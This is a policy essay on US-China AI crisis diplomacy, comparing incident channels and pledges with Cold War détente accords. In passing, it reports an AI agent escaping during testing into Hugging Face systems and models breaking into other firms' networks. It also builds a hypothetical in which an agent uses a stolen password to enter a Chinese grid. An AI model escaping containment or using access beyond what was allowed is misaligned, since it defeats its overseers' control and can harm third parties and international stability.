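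The comparison does not hold for motives. Each superpower wanted its own client to do well, but neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a criminal gang uses AI to shut down hospitals. The threat from such groups may therefore give the two governments a reason to cooperate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes this argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which calls misuse by nonstate actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent said in May that the two governments would soon discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from such actors.

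Governments have more legal power over companies in their own territory than the Soviet Union had over Egypt. The harder cases would be groups that one government tolerates because they mostly attack the other.

### Overselling turns disputes into charges of bad faith

After Angola, American critics could say that Moscow had cheated, and that Ford and Kissinger had been foolish to trust it. The Trump administration may be taking a similar risk. AsiaOne reported that Bessent presented the pledge on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If American intelligence finds next year that China is testing a fully autonomous drone swarm, critics will say that Xi broke his word, even though nobody has published a text of the pledge to judge the test against.

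Crisis lines raise expectations too. Freeman and McFarland suspect that American officials, used to the Soviet hot line, assumed that Beijing would treat a call as urgent. When Beijing refused a call about its balloon in February 2023, Washington was all the more annoyed because it thought the two sides had set up the line for that kind of event.

Still, this lesson has the least evidence behind it. It comes from one country in one decade, when Americans had other reasons to turn against détente. Publicity can also help, since an official who wants a budget for the incident channel can cite the president's announcement. And China's readout did not mention the military pledge, so nobody has oversold it to the Chinese public.

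### Statements are worth most when officials turn them into procedures

The US and Soviet navies had signal rules and an annual review, and their agreement outlasted détente. Several proposals for AI borrow from agreements of that period. Ruhl suggests a version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, under which each country might also give notice of major AI training runs or new AI-enabled weapons. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement between the US and Chinese defense ministries. The body would define incidents, exchange routine information, set up notification and review incidents afterwards.

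Progress has been slow so far. According to Karson and Koh, China's foreign ministry announced the AI dialogue after the May summit, and Washington made matching statements four months later.

The objection to this lesson is that China and the United States already have procedures, and these have often failed. American officials spent years negotiating the defense telephone link, which the two sides agreed to in 2008, but it did not help in the crises of 2022 and 2023. In August 2022, Beijing cut off contacts with Washington, including the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, which Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model.

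Karson and Koh would have civilians run the AI channel because military contacts are more exposed to politics. That might help a little, but Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones. Even with good procedures, leaders can suspend a channel whenever they want to show displeasure.

### Principles first or procedures first?

Chinese leaders, like Soviet ones, usually want to settle principles at the top before experts work out the details. In *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building* (2022), Yu Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, asked whether this approach built trust in the Cold War and could do so again. He examined the Cuban missile crisis, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the INF Treaty, but not the accords of 1972 and 1973, which are the purest case of settling principles first and a discouraging one.

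Yu finds that leaders made a difference each time. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, leaders on both sides accepted that they must never fight a nuclear war. Moscow's delegation to the naval talks included the second- to fifth-ranking officers of its navy, which may have freed it from some of the usual constraints on Soviet negotiators. Gorbachev overcame resistance from his own military to sign the INF Treaty.

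These cases are good evidence that leaders matter, but much weaker evidence that principles should come first. Kennedy and Khrushchev learned from a near disaster rather than a declaration. Washington had proposed the naval talks in 1967, and the navies signed their agreement four days before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles. The INF Treaty is a better example of principles coming first, because the Geneva declaration preceded it by two years, but the arms talks began before the declaration.

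Yu himself writes that Chinese leaders are more likely to treat the INF Treaty as a warning than as a model, because they blame Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse. He also writes that political will at the top cannot guarantee good crisis management unless China's ministries, armed forces and coast guard coordinate better. Americans who prefer to start with procedures could agree with this last point.

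American officials have tended to start with the crisis line, and they complain that Beijing seldom answers it. Freeman and McFarland's account largely bears them out:

| Year | Event | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | American and Chinese military aircraft collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
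| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | The American military chief, General Mark Milley, gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | The US House speaker visits Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defense minister refuses the defense secretary's call |

Beijing has reasons for this. In Freeman and McFarland's account, Chinese leaders think crisis lines are like seatbelts for speeding drivers, because they make Americans feel safe enough to keep operating near China's coast. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by making a quick reassuring call. Above all, Beijing thinks instability comes from Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests", which a crisis line cannot fix.

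The 2020 call was an exception because Beijing thought an attack might be coming and wanted to know whether it was. Beijing might or might not respond to a call about an AI accident. If a Chinese city lost power and Washington offered an explanation, Beijing would have good reason to listen. If a Chinese model was damaging American hospitals, Washington would be calling to complain, and Beijing has often left complaints unanswered.

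The Lima statement on nuclear decisions, the only AI pledge about weapons that both governments have confirmed in matching words, did not come purely from the top either. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Brookings helped to run those talks and may be giving itself some of the credit, but it is plausible that experts found a sentence both sides could accept and the leaders then adopted it. Leaders' approval and experts' preparation both seem necessary. I would worry less about which comes first than about whether Beijing treats the incident channel as part of its broader "strategic stability". If it does, it could close the channel in a quarrel over Taiwan, when an accident would be most dangerous.

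### Would Beijing exploit an AI accord?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to exploit any accord. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down. As precedents, they cite cheating by Germany on the Versailles Treaty and by the Soviet Union on arms control.

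They make a strong argument that checking would be difficult, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference. (They say that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.) *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly concludes that verifying AI in nuclear systems would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

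Their argument is strongest against a treaty that limits how capable AI systems may be, but no such treaty is on offer. A notification channel would not slow either country's AI development, and no American court would enforce a remark that Trump made to Xi. American law also does not guarantee good faith in diplomacy, since Kissinger committed the clearest breach in October 1973.

Those who favor limited exchanges mostly respond by narrowing their proposals. Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, carry only technical facts and leave out blame, so that neither side gives up an advantage by using it. Kyle Chan's suggestion to start with non-sensitive technical information follows the same logic. Xiao asks only for designated contact points at first, and for a halt to new sanctions just before talks, whereas Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Shenzhen.

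Beijing could exploit even a modest channel. It might accept American warnings and send none, or demand concessions for taking part, as Karson and Koh say it has done with earlier mechanisms. One precaution is to negotiate the channel separately from other disputes, and the September talks in New York left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Washington would soon notice if the channel were one-sided, and could stop using it without losing much.

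Some people on each side think the other wants an agreement because it is losing. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

### Where the comparison is weak

In 1972 the US and Soviet governments owned the weapons they were discussing, but private companies build the leading AI systems. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which much of the knowledge is in companies and universities while governments have the power to manage a crisis. In a recent case Xiao recounts, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source Chinese model helped to contain it. Xiao mentions no government involvement. An official on the incident channel might know less than the engineers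 involved, and would have to get the facts from a company with legal and reputational interests to protect.

AI incidents are also harder to detect, and better drafting cannot do much about that. Everyone knew within hours that Egypt had crossed the Suez Canal, and the argument was about who was responsible. An AI agent may spend weeks in a network before anyone notices, and the victim may never learn whether a laboratory, a criminal or an army sent it.

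China in 2026 also differs from the Soviet Union. Its trade with the United States was about $756 billion in 2021, according to Yu, so both countries have far more to lose from a rupture than Moscow and Washington did. That should make pledges easier to keep. But the Chinese scholar Hu Bo, cited by Freeman and McFarland, argues that the Cold War superpowers were militarily balanced while China and the United States are not, which makes Beijing less open about its forces because secrecy often helps the weaker side.

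The strongest similarity is that the Soviet and Chinese governments have both relied on a small group at the top to make decisions, which affects how quickly anyone can answer a message.

### An invented case: an AI agent in a power grid

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during routine tests (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Suppose an American laboratory asks an AI agent to forecast electricity demand, and the agent finds a stolen password online and uses it to enter a Chinese power company's network.

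Article IV itself would not apply, because nobody fears a nuclear war. The table instead uses a hypothetical clause, similar to Article IV, that would require the two governments to consult urgently whenever their relations appeared to involve a risk of conflict because of AI. It compares this clause with the incident channel as the two governments have publicly described it. Times are in Beijing time.

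| Time | Event | A clause like Article IV | The incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | The agent enters the network | No risk appears to anyone. Nobody is obliged to act. | Neither government knows. Nobody is obliged to act. |
| 9:00 a.m. | An engineer at the laboratory notices strange traffic | The clause binds only governments. Nobody is obliged to act. | The channel links only governments. Nobody is obliged to act. |
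| 2:00 p.m. | A substation shuts down, and the power company traces the intruder to American servers | Beijing sees a risk of conflict and arguably must consult. Washington knows nothing yet. | The channel is for reporting one's own models. Nobody is obliged to act. |
| 4:00 p.m. | The laboratory tells Washington | Washington must consult if it sees a risk of conflict, but it may see only an accident. | Washington can send a warning. No published rule obliges it to. |
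| 6:00 p.m. | Washington sends a message | Beijing must consult, but the clause names no official and sets no hour. | Nobody is obliged to acknowledge the message. |
| 8:00 p.m. | Beijing asks for the agent's records and prepares to retaliate | Both must try to avert a conflict. Nobody is obliged to hand over records or to wait. | Nobody is obliged to hand over records or to wait. |

American law might require the laboratory to report earlier, but neither arrangement would.

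The clause works badly at four o'clock. Washington has useful information, because it knows that nobody ordered an attack, but that knowledge also gives it little reason to think a conflict is near, so it may not feel obliged to call. Beijing thinks it is under attack and has little reason to trust anything Washington tells it.

The channel is better suited to this accident because Washington could use it without admitting that relations were in danger. Jiang proposes letting governments report an AI operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The "under investigation" category would let Washington write at four o'clock, before it knew everything.

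Washington could also make its message easier to believe. If it announced that the laboratory would shut the agent down at seven, the power company could check whether the intruder stopped then. A real attacker could also announce a time and stop, but it would have to give up its access.

This assumes that humans have several hours. The power company might have its own defensive AI, which could strike back at the American servers within seconds of finding the intruder. Jiang warns of this kind of exchange, in which each side mistakes the other's automatic defense for an attack. No person would have made a decision for the two governments to consult about.

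If the countries were reversed, a Chinese laboratory's agent would enter an American grid, and the laboratory would tell Beijing that afternoon. Going by Freeman and McFarland, Beijing might say nothing for days while its leaders agreed on a line. Washington would have to decide what to do about a blackout without knowing whether Beijing was silent because it was guilty, confused or still deliberating.

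### What would count as breaking the Shenzhen pledge?

The pledge that Bessent described raises the same difficulties, because it leaves both "major" military actions and human involvement undefined.

A case from the spring of 2026 is a useful test. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and wrongly reported that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept and board it, and officials found the mistake shortly before the operation. Lillis and Cohen first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the CNN report relies on four anonymous sources.

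Boarding one ship takes few troops, but it would likely have had a very large effect on relations with China. An American officer could honestly have called the operation minor while a Chinese officer honestly called it major.

Human involvement is easier to judge here, because a human wrote the report and humans planned the operation. The United States could have boarded the ship because of an AI-assisted error and still kept the Shenzhen pledge, since Bessent's wording is aimed at machines that make decisions and this one only gave advice. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns of the same problem on a larger scale, arguing that AI can amplify people's blind spots and bury them in information during a crisis, even if they keep the final decision.

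Ship defenses raise the opposite problem. Some defensive systems on warships can act without a human decision, according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank. If one on an American ship shot down a Chinese aircraft by mistake, Washington could say that a human was involved because a captain had switched the system on, or that defending a ship is not a "major action". Beijing would probably reject both answers, but no agreed wording would rule them out.

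A narrower promise would leave less room for this. Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her proposal at least identifies the targets, but compliance would be no easier to check, because an attack looks the same to its victim whether an officer or a program started it.

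The public knows how the report on the Chinese ship came about because four people talked to CNN. China cannot count on American leaks to learn how the Pentagon makes decisions, and the United States can expect far fewer leaks from the Chinese army.
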